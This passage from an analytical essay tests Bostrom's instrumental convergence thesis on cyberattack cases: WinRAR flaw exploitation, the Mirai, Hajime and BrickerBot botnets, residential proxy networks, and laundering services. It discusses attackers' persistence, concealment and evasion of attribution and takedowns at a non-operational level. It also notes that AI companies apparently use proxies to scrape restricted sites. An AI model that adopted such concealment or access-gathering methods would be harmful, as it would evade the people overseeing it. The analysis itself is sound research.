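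Copying is easier to see in the next stage. Check Point Research's *Amaranth-Dragon* (2026) follows a Chinese group that spies on governments and police forces in Southeast Asia. The flaw became public on 8 August, someone posted a free tool for exploiting it on 14 August, and Amaranth-Dragon first used the flaw on 18 August. The four-day gap after the free tool appeared makes borrowing a reasonable guess, but Check Point Research does not show that the group used that tool, and the group could have written its own exploit in the ten days after the flaw became public.

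Amaranth-Dragon had run three earlier campaigns in 2025 without the flaw, hiding its malware in ordinary compressed files. After it began using the flaw, it usually kept the same custom program for loading its malware and the same open-source software for controlling infected machines. In October it attacked the Philippine Coast Guard without using the flaw. It could evidently change its method of entry without changing the rest of the operation.

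Other groups followed. By January 2026 Google had attributed attacks through the flaw to at least three criminal groups, four Russian state groups and one group based in China, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect*. The price of an exploit had fallen from $80,000 to nothing in 38 days, and the number of users had grown. One would expect this if many actors had a use for the flaw but only some could afford an exploit at first. However, the free tool appeared just after the public announcement, so some of the later groups may not have known about the flaw before then.

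Exploit sellers depend on this range of buyers. Dataminr, a company that monitors online threats, reports that the seller zeroplayer allegedly sold the WinRAR exploit and another for the similar program WinZip, priced at $100,000. In November 2025, zeroplayer offered one for Microsoft Office at $300,000. Google's researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability*, describe sellers whose customers have purposes ranging from ransomware to state intelligence gathering.

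A seller can develop one product for all these customers because each needs to break into computers. If a spy agency and a ransomware gang each paid $80,000 for the same exploit, that would be better evidence of Goal Pursuit than two free downloads, since each would have given up something substantial to get it. But the buyers are unknown, and customers of a single seller did not find their method independently.

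### From breaking in to using the machine

An intrusion has roughly three stages: getting in, staying in and using the machine. The actors in these cases resemble each other less with each stage.

| Stage | What actors with different apparent goals shared | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The same flaw, often with public tools | Some had an exploit before the public did |
| Staying in | Ways to return or keep malware running | The defacer had no evident need to stay |
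| Using the machine | Theft of passwords and access keys | Mining, bank fraud, espionage and a public warning |

Access to a machine is useful for almost any purpose, so the fact that actors with different goals all want it fits the thesis but is close to trivial. A more demanding test is whether different actors change their method when conditions change. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) offers some evidence. Weak or missing passwords accounted for 47.1% of the break-ins it analysed on Google's cloud service in the first half of 2025, but only 27.2% in the second half, when flaws in other companies' software accounted for 44.5%. The report describes this shift among both coin miners and state spies, and suggests that Google's stronger default protections may have closed the easier routes.

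If that is right, actors with different aims responded in the same way to a change in their environment. But Google has an interest in crediting its own protections, and the totals do not show whether the same groups changed their methods or new groups arrived. Google's response teams investigated a separate set of incidents across several cloud providers. Software flaws accounted for only 2% of those break-ins and stolen or misused identities for 83%, so the shift may be limited to certain kinds of target.

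Criminals and spies who exploited the WinRAR flaw used the same method to make their malware start whenever the victim logged in. This isn't strong evidence that they all valued lasting access, because the exploit provided it as part of the break-in. A group that wanted only a quick look at the victim's files would have left much the same trace.

The Japanese server provides better evidence, because intruders there tried to keep control in different ways. One installed HISONIC, another set the remote-access tool to restart every hour, and a third combined SNOWLIGHT with a separate control program. Microsoft saw other methods elsewhere, including new user accounts and legitimate remote-management software. If different people chose these tools, they reached a similar instrumental goal in different ways. But they may have learned from the same manuals that an intruder should secure a way back,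 so their choices are only partly independent.

Miners and spies both have good reasons to keep their access, because mining software earns more the longer it runs and a spy can read documents written after the break-in. The defacer needed only enough time to replace a web page, and JPCERT/CC does not connect any of the backdoors to the defacement. This fits the backdoor example in the previous section, in which lasting access helps only an intruder who may want something later.

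The defacement is also an exception to the shared interest in concealment. Larsen describes criminals who disguised their miners as ordinary system programs. Amaranth-Dragon set its servers to answer only computers in the countries it was targeting, which made its attacks harder to study. But the warning on the Japanese site had to be visible to have any effect, and it led to the discovery that put everyone else's access at risk. Whoever posted it may still have wanted to hide their identity, as almost any intruder might, but hiding the break-in is useful only if the plan depends on the owner not noticing.

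The groups differ most in how they use the machines they break into. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Turla, a Russian group, used the WinRAR flaw and baited its victims with documents about Ukrainian military activity and drones. A criminal group used the same flaw to install a browser extension that inserted fake content into the pages of two Brazilian banks and stole customers' login details.

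Stolen credentials are the main exception. Microsoft saw intruders use React2Shell to search for passwords and access keys, including keys for cloud computing and AI services. These credentials could let them move to other systems. Access keys are useful for mining, spying or resale, so stealing them is a good example of what Bostrom calls resource acquisition.

Two campaigns from November 2026 show how much attackers' actions can still differ after the theft. In React2Keys, an attacker used React2Shell to steal more than 50,000 credentials from over 400 organisations, checked that they worked and stockpiled them, according to *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026). CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, the investigators' own account, adds that the attacker used stolen resources to support further attacks. The attacker also planted a login key that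 kept working after the owner had fixed the flaw (ThreatRoundup, *React2Keys*, 2026).

The other campaign, React2STEAL, used the same flaw to steal similar secrets but published them. According to McDaniel (2026), in *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions*, it ran from hijacked accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and posted the secrets in public collections there. The attackers may have wanted to embarrass the victims or just to have a convenient place to collect the secrets, and we cannot tell which from the method alone.

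### Inferring a goal from the tools left behind

The comparison so far relies on goals that analysts mostly inferred from tools and targets, and some of these inferences are much safer than others. A program that steals logins for two Brazilian banks has few uses besides fraud. A miner's purpose is also fairly specific, since all it directly produces is money, even if nobody knows what the money is for. A backdoor, however, could serve almost any purpose.

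JPCERT/CC calls the attackers' objectives unclear, despite the links between their tools and known espionage groups, and suggests only that they may have wanted the server as a base for later attacks. According to SecurityWeek, another cluster, UNC6588, installed a backdoor that Chinese hackers have typically used for espionage, but Google could not determine the cluster's motive in this case.

Instrumental convergence is harder to test because the more goals a tool serves, the better it illustrates the thesis but the less it reveals about its user's goal. It is therefore circular to cite an "espionage" label as evidence that two intruders' goals differ if the label is based on who used the backdoor before.

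A tool is not reliable evidence of who is using it. JPCERT/CC cites a link between the program SNOWLIGHT and UNC5174, but Google saw UNC6586, a cluster it tracks separately, install the same program. Amaranth-Dragon's usual control software is open source, and legitimate security testers use it too. Security Affairs notes that the two China-linked groups Amazon identified both hide behind large, shared anonymising networks, which make precise attribution difficult.

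Even what an intruder takes may not reveal the motive. Of the incidents that Google's response teams investigated, 45% involved data theft with no extortion attempt by the time of the investigation. Some thieves were spies, including a group linked to Iran that kept access to one victim for more than two years. But criminals also stole data quietly before finding a way to make money from it, so an investigator who arrived early could easily confuse them with spies.

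A group's targets can be better evidence of its goal, particularly when they form a pattern. Check Point Research infers Amaranth-Dragon's interest in political intelligence from repeated attacks on government bodies, often timed to local events. The group's server settings also showed which countries each campaign targeted. This evidence does not depend on the backdoor, so it can support a claim that the group's goal differs from the Brazilian bank thieves'.

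RomCom is harder to classify. ESET says the group carries out both conventional cybercrime and espionage. It infers a geopolitical motive for the WinRAR campaign from its targets in finance, manufacturing, defence and logistics, but a criminal might also want to break into a bank or a manufacturer. None of the targets in ESET's data was compromised, so there was no later theft or ransom demand to clarify the motive.

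The companies disagree about whether RomCom and UNC2596 are the same group. ESET treats the two names as interchangeable. According to The Hacker News, Google reserves UNC2596 for the cluster behind the Cuba ransomware and tracks RomCom as UNC4895, though the Cuba cluster has used RomCom's malware and the two may be linked. There may be one group with two goals, as ESET's account suggests, or two groups that share a tool, as Google's does. Given this uncertainty, a careful comparison should exclude RomCom from Google's list of four Russian state groups. It can still include Turla and the Brazilian bank thieves, whose targets are much stronger evidence that their goals differ.

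## Three botnets with different purposes on the same devices

In the second half of 2016, three botnets began to spread through the same kinds of poorly protected household devices, such as home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Mirai's operators used the devices to knock websites offline. Hajime's author claimed to be protecting the devices. BrickerBot's author destroyed many of them to stop botnets like Mirai from using them.

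Researchers can watch a botnet for months to see what its operator does with the captured devices. This activity is better evidence of purpose than the tools an intruder leaves on one server.

### Mirai

Each device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses and, if another device answered, tried a few common factory-set passwords. When one worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. The operator could then order all the infected devices to flood one target with traffic.

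Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the botnet's history from July 2016 to February 2017. They relied mainly on a network telescope, which records the traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million largely unused internet addresses. Mirai's messages were easy to recognise because a normally random number in each one matched the destination address. The telescope received 116.2 billion such messages, compared with about 86 expected by chance. The researchers also examined 1,028 samples of the malware, and recorded the operators' orders by connecting to their servers with a program that posed as an infected device.

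Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, then peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000. These figures count the devices active at the start of each hour, not every device that Mirai ever infected.

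Some of Mirai's best-known features came late. In mid-September it began to delete its own program file after starting, which made it harder to find but meant that it disappeared when the device restarted. Concealment and survival are both useful for most purposes, but here the operators gave up some survival for more concealment. A sample from 29 September, the day before someone published the source code, also shut down rival malware and closed the entry points that Mirai itself had used.

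Antonakakis and colleagues used the recorded orders to identify 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including game servers, a Liberian telephone company, political websites and a Russian cooking blog. Services that launch attacks for paying customers have a similar mixture of targets. If Mirai's operators ran such services, their own goal was probably money, whatever their customers' motives were. The attack on the company Dyn disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, but it was probably an attempt to hit gaming services.

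### Hajime

Researchers first reported Hajime in October 2016, according to the security company Radware. It infected many of the same devices as Mirai. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked it from December 2016 for *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019) and found no record of any attack. Hajime only spread and updated itself. In a message sent to the infected devices, its author claimed to be a "white hat" (a hacker who improves security) who was securing the devices.

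Hajime's behaviour fits that claim but does not prove it. On entering a device, it closed four common entry points, which kept out other malware and presumably also prevented a second infection by Hajime. But Herwig and colleagues warned that Hajime's author could send new software to nearly all the devices within about a day, and so could use the botnet for attacks. An author saving it for a later attack would have behaved in much the same way. Like the intruder's backdoor in the earlier example, the botnet let its author decide later how to use the devices.

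Estimates of Hajime's size vary widely. Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017) reported that the security company Kaspersky had counted 297,499 infected devices, while Symantec, another security company, had earlier estimated tens of thousands. Herwig and colleagues found about 40,000 active devices at a time in early 2018 and a peak of 95,746 that May.

The figures differ partly because Herwig and colleagues began this count about nine months after Kaspersky's figure appeared, and partly because the two counts covered different periods. Kaspersky added up the devices that contacted its decoys, while Herwig and colleagues counted the devices they could reach in each 20-minute period. Their method misses some devices but avoids mixing current infections with old ones.

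It is also hard to tell whether two sightings are of the same device. Internet providers often change a customer's IP address, so one device may appear under several addresses, and in some places many customers share an address, so several devices look like one. Devices infected by Hajime are easier to tell apart because each one created a long random key. During two stable periods in 2018, each key in Brazil appeared at about 1.3 addresses on average, while in China about 3.6 keys shared each address.

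Counting keys overstates the number of devices, however, because a device got a new key when Hajime reinfected it after a restart or when the author updated the core program. Over four months, Herwig and colleagues collected 10.5 million keys from 5.4 million addresses, although fewer than 100,000 devices were ever active at once. Estimates of one botnet's size can therefore range from tens of thousands of devices to several million, depending on the method.

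### BrickerBot

BrickerBot's author, who used the names Janit0r and The Doctor, explained the project to the news site BleepingComputer. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, the aim was to fight the botnets behind the 2016 attacks, including Mirai. The author claimed to have written 84 routines that tried to secure devices, and called destruction "Plan B", for devices too badly designed to protect. BrickerBot made those devices useless by erasing their storage.

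BrickerBot's author also called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", comparing it to a harsh medical treatment. Gizmodo noted that the author did not specify how BrickerBot tried to secure devices before disabling them, so it is unclear how often securing them worked or how seriously the author pursued it.

BrickerBot's author claimed two million destroyed devices in the interview and more than ten million when retiring in December 2017. *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*, a BleepingComputer report reposted by the Bangladeshi government's computer emergency team (BGD e-GOV CIRT), adds that the author may have been a group. Both totals rest on the author's word, and the security company F5 also treats the ten million as a claim.

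Hajime's keys suggest how such a total could be wrong even if the author was honest. A program that logs every address where it tries to erase a device would count some devices several times if the erasure failed or the device's address changed, so ten million log entries might represent far fewer broken routers.

The stated aim is easier to believe than the claimed total. Someone who wanted to rent out the devices or use them for attacks would have had no reason to erase them. But BrickerBot's author may also have wanted recognition. The farewell claimed responsibility for a list of outages at internet providers, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*. Wanting fame and wanting to clean up the internet could both lead someone to destroy the devices.

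### What the three had in common

| | Mirai | Hajime | BrickerBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent purpose | Attacks, many probably for paying customers | Protection, according to its author | Keeping devices out of botnets, according to its author |
| Spreading | Infected devices searched for new ones | Infected devices searched for new ones, with more ways in | Searched the internet for vulnerable devices |
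| Shutting out rivals | Closed entry points and stopped rival malware | Closed entry points | Tried to secure devices, then destroyed them |
| Surviving a restart | No | On some devices, from March 2018 | No need, as the damage was meant to last |
| Resisting takedown | Weak, because it relied on central servers | Strong, because devices passed updates to each other | Unclear; the author retired |
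| Holding devices | Until a restart or a takeover | Often for only a few hours at a time | Did not need to |

All three botnets shut out rivals, but perhaps for different kinds of reasons. Mirai's operators kept other botnets away to gain more devices for their attacks, so exclusion was an instrumental goal. If the creators of Hajime and BrickerBot told the truth, keeping botnets away was close to their whole purpose, which makes it closer to a final goal. In that case, only Mirai's behaviour is a clear example of the kind of goal that the thesis is about.

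Keeping control of devices is a better test of the thesis. Neither attackers nor protectors need to value a stranger's camera for its own sake, yet Mirai's operators and Hajime's author both tried to keep control of such devices. Mirai's operators needed them for the next attack. Hajime's author needed to keep them because the program's protection probably lasted only while it was running, and a device that restarted without it would be open to Mirai again.

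BrickerBot's author declared nearly the same aim as Hajime's, but solved the problem permanently by breaking the devices. Hajime, the other apparent protector, kept its devices, as the attackers did. An actor's final goal therefore did not determine whether it kept devices.

This makes BrickerBot an awkward case for Bostrom's claim about resource acquisition. That claim allows for exceptions where an agent cannot easily gain or use more resources, but BrickerBot's author seems to have had easy access to plenty of devices. They were still more of a threat than an asset, since the author had no apparent use for them and a rival could take them over. Destroying a resource can make sense for an actor that cares more about what its rivals have than about what it has itself.

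One exception does not refute a thesis about a wide range of goals. According to Slashdot, BrickerBot's author also collected other resources, including at least one attack method that exploited a flaw unknown to the device's maker. The farewell message appeared on hundreds of hacked routers, so the author had evidently not destroyed every device within reach. A narrower claim still holds, that all three needed access and knowledge of flaws, but only some needed to keep the devices they entered. The person who defaced the Japanese website with a warning was in a similar position to BrickerBot's author, though the warning left the server working.

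Self-preservation also varied. Hajime, the apparent protector, was designed to be harder to shut down than the attackers. Mirai depended on a few central servers, which the police or an internet provider could shut down. Hajime's devices found each other through the public network used by the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and passed on updates carrying the author's digital signature. Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to stop this, such as blocking Hajime's entries in that network or the addresses of infected devices. They concluded that none would work well without harming BitTorrent, and noted that blocking addresses could also cut off innocent users.

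In March 2018 Hajime's author added a way for it to survive restarts on the most common type of infected device. The typical lifetime of a key rose only from 5.6 hours in a period before the change to 6.9 hours in a period after it, and between those periods the author had also begun to infect new kinds of device. A device probably created a new key whenever the program restarted, so some infections may have lasted longer than their keys.

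One possible reason for the contrast is that Mirai's operators could easily replace lost devices. With free source code and a large supply of insecure cameras, an operator could rebuild a botnet in days. But when a protector's botnet disappears, every device it protected is left exposed. If this explanation is right, survival was useful for both purposes, but only Hajime's author had enough reason to work for it. In Thorstad's terms, that fits Goal Realization but not Goal Pursuit.

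### How much was copying?

The three projects were not independent. Mirai developed from older malware called BASHLITE and reused most of its passwords. Herwig and colleagues found that early versions of Hajime imitated many of Mirai's infection methods. Mirai and Hajime also both avoided the internet addresses of the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard. An operator has an obvious reason to avoid the military, but two authors are very unlikely to have chosen the same four organizations by chance, which suggests copying.

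Hajime also began exploiting a flaw in home routers on 27 December 2016, a month after Mirai's operators did. Herwig and colleagues attributed 96.6% of the 125 million exploit attempts in their data to Hajime and 3.3% to Mirai. They identified these attempts from traces in the internet's address system, so the figures are a sample. But the figures suggest that Hajime's author, who was apparently trying to protect devices, saw the value of a method that attackers had tried first and had a separate reason to use it.

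This weakens the case as a test of convergence, but it still has some value. Spreading through insecure devices counts as a single discovery that several people used for different ends. The same may be true of closing entry points, since the earliest reports of Hajime came after the release of Mirai's code. But Hajime's network had no central servers, and Hajime later became able to survive restarts. The original Mirai had neither feature, so Hajime's author must have got these ideas elsewhere.

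The older Carna botnet is better evidence that the basic method suits different goals. In 2012 its creators took over about 420,000 devices that had factory-set passwords or none, and used them to measure the internet. Carna appeared four years before Mirai, so it cannot have copied Mirai, though Mirai's creators could have learned from Carna. Researchers, attackers and apparent protectors all found a use for the same insecure devices, but it is much less certain that each had the idea separately.

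### Competition among Mirai's descendants

After the release of Mirai's code on 30 September 2016, anyone with modest skills could run a version of it. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests many separate operators. The operators also attacked each other. When the researchers grouped the control servers by the orders they sent, they found that Mirai attacks had targeted 26 of the 93 groups.

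Improving the software did not guarantee success. One version gained new passwords quickly but ranked 19th of the 33 by the researchers' measure of activity. The version behind the attack on Dyn ranked first, although its samples showed no sign of development. As with Alchian's firms, an observer who looked only at the largest botnet might wrongly assume that its operator had improved the software.

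Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) includes a study with Doerr, first published in 2020, that followed this competition in early 2018. They set up 7,500 decoy devices and recorded 300 million login attempts from about 204,000 sources. They could identify most versions of Mirai because the commands each version sent included its name. A weakness in how Mirai chose random addresses also let them work out when each device had become infected.

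Thirty-nine versions of the malware competed for a limited supply of devices. Of all new infections, 88.5% were on devices that some version had infected before. A restart removed the malware but left the device vulnerable, so any version could soon infect it. About 28,000 devices passed from one version to another at least once during the study, while roughly 175,000 carried only one version.

Operators seem to have worked hard to keep the devices they had infected. After a restart, the average device caught a new infection within 33 hours, but reinfection by the same version took only an hour and a half on average. Griffioen and Doerr suggest that operators may have noticed when a device went silent and used a list of known passwords to infect it again, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside the botnets.

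That effort was necessary because the botnets barely replaced their losses. About 27,200 devices became infected each day and 26,800 recovered. On average, each infected device led to 1.0033 new infections, barely enough to keep the total steady. Griffioen and Doerr concluded that Mirai and its descendants would have died out if operators had not kept starting new infections from their own servers.

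The competition also allowed for both learning and selection. The original Mirai closed one common entry point but left open an alternative that it also searched for, and 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one version. The developers of the MASUTA and SORA versions appear to have corrected this mistake, since the researchers found no rivals running beside them. Operators of smaller botnets also copied passwords from larger ones, while operators of large botnets copied less, and only from each other.

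Most of these operators probably had similar aims, so their rivalry is weak evidence about actors with different final goals. It does show that operators had a strong incentive to lock others out. Any operator who left a device open risked losing it, whether the next intruder wanted to attack a game server or protect the device's owner.

In one network that Griffioen and Doerr examined closely, Hajime infections lasted nine times as long as the average. The versions called MASUTA and MIORI lasted only 32 and 106 minutes on average before the device restarted. The researchers suspect that some malware crashed the devices. Hajime's new ability to survive restarts is unlikely to explain its lead, because that feature arrived only in the last days of March 2018, at the end of the study period. Better-made software is a more likely reason, though data from one network is limited evidence.

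### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Factory-set passwords are still a common weakness ten years after Mirai, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, but the largest recent botnets also infect devices in new ways. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was the basis for Kimwolf in October 2025. CyberScoop describes Kimwolf as an Android version of Aisuru that spread by abusing residential proxy networks. This let it reach devices that a home network would normally shield from the internet.

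On 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site hit by a Mirai attack in 2016, reported that the four had compromised more than three million devices. Akamai, a company that took part in the operation, estimated Aisuru and Kimwolf at one to four million devices. Neither figure is directly comparable with Mirai's peak of 600,000, which counted only devices active at one time.

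Two months later Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity also accuses him of attacking and harassing its author and a security researcher. If that is true, he might have been trying to stop an investigation, which would be self-protection in the instrumental sense, or he might simply have wanted revenge, which would not.

The operators of all four botnets sold access to infected devices, and some of the resulting attacks came with demands for money. Aisuru and Kimwolf are much larger than the botnets of 2016, but they are weak evidence of convergence because their common origin and apparently shared commercial aim are enough to explain why they behaved alike.

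In August 2026, Poireault described a botnet built on Mirai's framework that turns devices into lasting proxies, in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies*. Restarting a device removed the original Mirai, which mattered little to an operator who needed many devices for a short attack. A proxy is useful only while it stays connected, so its operator has more reason to make the infection last.

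## Hundreds of groups renting the same home internet addresses

A group that wants to hide behind other people's home devices can rent them from a residential proxy network instead of hijacking them itself. Google's researchers watched two such networks, IPIDEA and NetNut, and found hundreds of groups using each, including criminals and spies. That is far more groups than in the software flaw or botnet cases. But these groups also shared suppliers, so the market may explain their similar behaviour as much as their own reasoning does.

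### How a proxy network works

The operator first needs software running on devices in people's homes. Some devices are sold with it already installed. In November 2026 Google announced the takedown of a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes and blamed the Chinese manufacturer for installing the software, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Several proxy services resold the boxes' internet addresses.

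Other devices join when their owners install an app. IPIDEA, run by a Chinese company of the same name, paid developers for each download of an app that contained its code (The Hacker News, 2026). The app worked as advertised but also turned the device into an exit node, the point where a customer's traffic reaches the open internet. IPIDEA also openly offered people money for their "unused bandwidth".

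Each device on IPIDEA's network contacted a first server, which directed it to some of the network's roughly 7,400 second-tier servers. The device regularly checked those servers for traffic to pass on. The destination website would record the household's address instead of the customer's.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) explains that home internet addresses are good cover because providers reassign them often, so a bad reputation does not last, and because blocking one may cut off an innocent household. Customers can also choose addresses close to their target. Lumen, a network company whose researchers helped with the action against both networks, found scripts for this on a server that a card fraudster in Vietnam had left open. The scripts tested addresses from several proxy services, discarded any on fraud blacklists, and kept those in the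 US state where the next fraud would take place.

Dubois (2026) reports in *The FBI & Google Disrupt NetNut’s Residential Proxy Network* that customers could buy access to NetNut without giving a real name, and that its resellers checked even less. Many customers have lawful purposes, such as comparing prices or testing apps. Lumen has also seen AI companies use proxies to collect training data from websites that restrict this.

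The Institute for Security and Technology writes that very few of the devices carry malware and that most run seemingly normal software. But Lumen, which tracks nearly 20 million addresses a day, is confident that almost none of the owners joined willingly. Lumen looks for malicious networks, which explains part of the difference. The rest may depend on whether an ordinary app that secretly relays traffic counts as malware.

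### What Google counted

In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA addresses. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Some were getting into victims' online services and internal systems, and others were password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Their motives were cybercrime, espionage and information operations, according to The Hacker News. In one week of June, Google (2026) saw 316 threat clusters, again including both criminals and spies, using addresses it suspected were NetNut's.

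These are large numbers, and the aims behind them are diverse. But the counts leave several things open.

The number of clusters may differ from the number of groups. For example, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, links two extortion campaigns to separate clusters in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), but suspects that both belong to the criminal group FIN11. If both clusters rented proxies in the same week, one gang might be counted twice. Analysts also disagree about where one group ends and another begins, as they do over RomCom. Mandiant notes that others use the names UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon for the same Chinese spies, while Google currently treats them as two clusters.

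Google can count only the groups it tracks, and the published figures do not include the total. If it tracks 600 groups, more than 90% of them used IPIDEA in a single week, which would make proxies close to universal. If it tracks 6,000, about 9% did, which would make proxies a minority choice.

Some of the 550 groups may not have been IPIDEA's customers. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in the networks of supposed competitors, so a group using one of them could have paid another supplier. This overlap weakens the claim that all the groups used one supplier, but not the finding that hundreds of them hid behind home addresses.

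The counts of 550 and 316 cover different networks, and Google acted against IPIDEA between the two weeks, so the difference between the counts is not a trend either.

Neither count seems to be broken down by motive. The nearest substitute is Mandiant's breakdown of all the threat clusters it observed in 2025, of which 41% were financially motivated and 16% were engaged in espionage. Those clusters came from break-ins that Mandiant investigated, and proxy customers could be a very different mixture. But a test of convergence depends less on the exact shares than on whether both kinds of group are present in reasonable numbers. Even if only 5% of the 550 clusters were engaged in espionage, that would be more than 25.

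### Why so many groups rent the same cover

Concealment is useful for almost any illicit aim, and a cheap common supplier makes one form of it the default. Both factors may explain why these groups rent the same addresses, but Bostrom's thesis predicts only that concealment is useful.

Paying to hide is some evidence that a group has its own reasons to do so and, as with exploits, is better evidence of Goal Pursuit than a free download would be. However, Lumen describes the large services' prices as extremely low, so buying from them does not show that a group values concealment very much. The groups may also have heard of the service in the same places. An IPIDEA spokesperson admitted that the company had advertised on hacker forums, but said it opposed abuse.

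A criminal may hide mainly to stay out of prison. A spy who works for their own government from inside that country has little fear of arrest and is more likely to be protecting the operation. A company that collects web pages lawfully may only need to look like an ordinary visitor, because websites often block traffic from data centres. If these actors do use home internet addresses for different reasons, they are a better example of convergence than a group of actors who all want to avoid arrest.

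These groups share an interest in hiding their location, but not in keeping their break-ins secret. Mandiant found that spies had typically been inside a network for 122 days before anyone noticed. In ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time. Because a ransomware gang has to demand a ransom to get paid, it eventually has to reveal the break-in, as the person who defaced the Japanese website did. It still has reason to hide its location, so a proxy can be useful to both the gang and the spies.

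### What happened after the takedowns

If groups rent home addresses mainly because they are cheap, making the addresses scarce should push those groups to hide in other ways or to hide less. Takedowns may be a poor test of this, because proxy operators replaced what they had lost so quickly that their customers may hardly have noticed.

| Service | What happened to it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
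| NSOCKS | Lumen disrupted its botnet in 2024 | It resold addresses from other services, including IPIDEA and NetNut |
| IPIDEA | Google took down many of its domains in January 2026 | It kept running with fewer devices and had outgrown its old size by July |
| NetNut | The FBI seized its domains and Google disabled its accounts in July 2026 | It went dark, but most of its recent addresses turned up on other networks |
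| ASOCKS | Dutch police disrupted its botnet | It sent traffic through two other services almost at once |

Google reports that operators who lose devices start buying capacity from their competitors, which in effect makes them resellers. NSOCKS warned its customers that some of the new addresses might be of "worse quality". Lumen describes resale as both a source of profit and a safety net, because an operator that sells to its rivals can also buy from them in an emergency. Cooperation is a useful means for these operators, but they all seem to want money, so this is not an example of different goals converging on the same means.

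The size of IPIDEA's loss is uncertain. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports that Lumen's daily count fell from about 8.5 million devices to 5 million, or roughly 40%, in the first days. Lumen's later report puts the lasting reduction at 25%. CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* reports that the network had recovered to about 10 million addresses by July.

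NetNut collapsed more completely, falling from about 1.2 million addresses an hour to almost none in roughly 60 hours, according to *Measuring the NetNut takedown* by Layer3 Intel, a company that tracks proxy addresses. The company also found that 78.8% of the addresses seen on NetNut in its last two days appeared on other proxy networks within two weeks.

Home addresses come and go all the time, so that figure needs a comparison. Layer3 Intel repeated the calculation for a date in early June, when NetNut was running normally, and got 86.3%. The takedown made a fairly small difference. Layer3 Intel estimates that it removed from the market about a million of the 33 million addresses seen on NetNut in its final month. As with Hajime, these are counts of addresses, not devices.

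There is less evidence about the customers. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut "gained significant popularity" after the action against IPIDEA. Brundage considered the two services about equal in price and quality, so moving between them would have been easy. Lumen likewise says buyers may have favourite networks but will take proxies from whoever sells them. The card fraudster in Vietnam had scripts ready for several services and could presumably have managed without any one of them.

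These accounts suggest that customers want home internet addresses and don't care much which brand supplies them. But none of the accounts follows a particular gang or spy unit from one service to another. NetNut's new customers could have been resellers or web scrapers, and Google's figures don't show how many of June's 316 clusters were among January's 550 groups. So we can't tell whether the same groups switched suppliers or different groups took their place.

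The takedowns also do not show what happens when home addresses become expensive. Hiding probably cost most customers little more than before, because other networks sold similar addresses. Measuring how much the groups depend on cheap supply would require a period when home addresses were scarce everywhere, which resale has so far prevented.

### Groups with their own relays

Some groups use private relay networks even though they could rent. The best-documented case here is a botnet associated with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*, a summary of Lumen's research, describes how one part of the botnet secretly transferred data while another, called JDY, scanned for possible targets. After the FBI disrupted the botnet in January 2024, the data-transfer part largely died out, but JDY survived and grew to more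 than 1,500 routers and other devices.

A group that maintains its own relays shows more commitment to concealment than one that pays a few dollars for a proxy, so cheap supply cannot fully explain its behaviour. It may have wanted to avoid the risks of sharing. Other customers' crimes can put a rented address on a blacklist, which is why the card fraudster had to check each one, and a proxy seller might keep records that the police could later seize. A state unit can afford to avoid these risks, though Lumen's findings do not establish that this was the motive.

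Volt Typhoon's botnet still used the same basic method of hiding behind ordinary people's devices, which its builders could have learned from the commercial market. It is also only one case, and it is unclear how many other groups have private relays. Google's counts of IPIDEA and NetNut users would miss any group that used only private relays, so the counts may understate how many groups conceal themselves and make the groups' methods look more alike than they are.

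## Money laundering services shared by gangs, spies and ransomware groups

Money laundering hides where money came from. Like residential proxies, it is a form of concealment that many groups buy from specialists. The authorities sometimes report what a launderer's customers wanted the money for, which Google's counts of proxy users do not show. Three services that British and American agencies have investigated therefore help to establish whether money is a final goal or only a means, which is a difficulty in testing the thesis.

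### Smart and TGR

The National Crime Agency's *Operation Destabilise*, published in December 2024, described Britain's investigation of Smart and TGR, two Russian-speaking networks that worked together. For a fee, the networks collected money in one country and made the same value available in another, often by exchanging cash for cryptocurrency.

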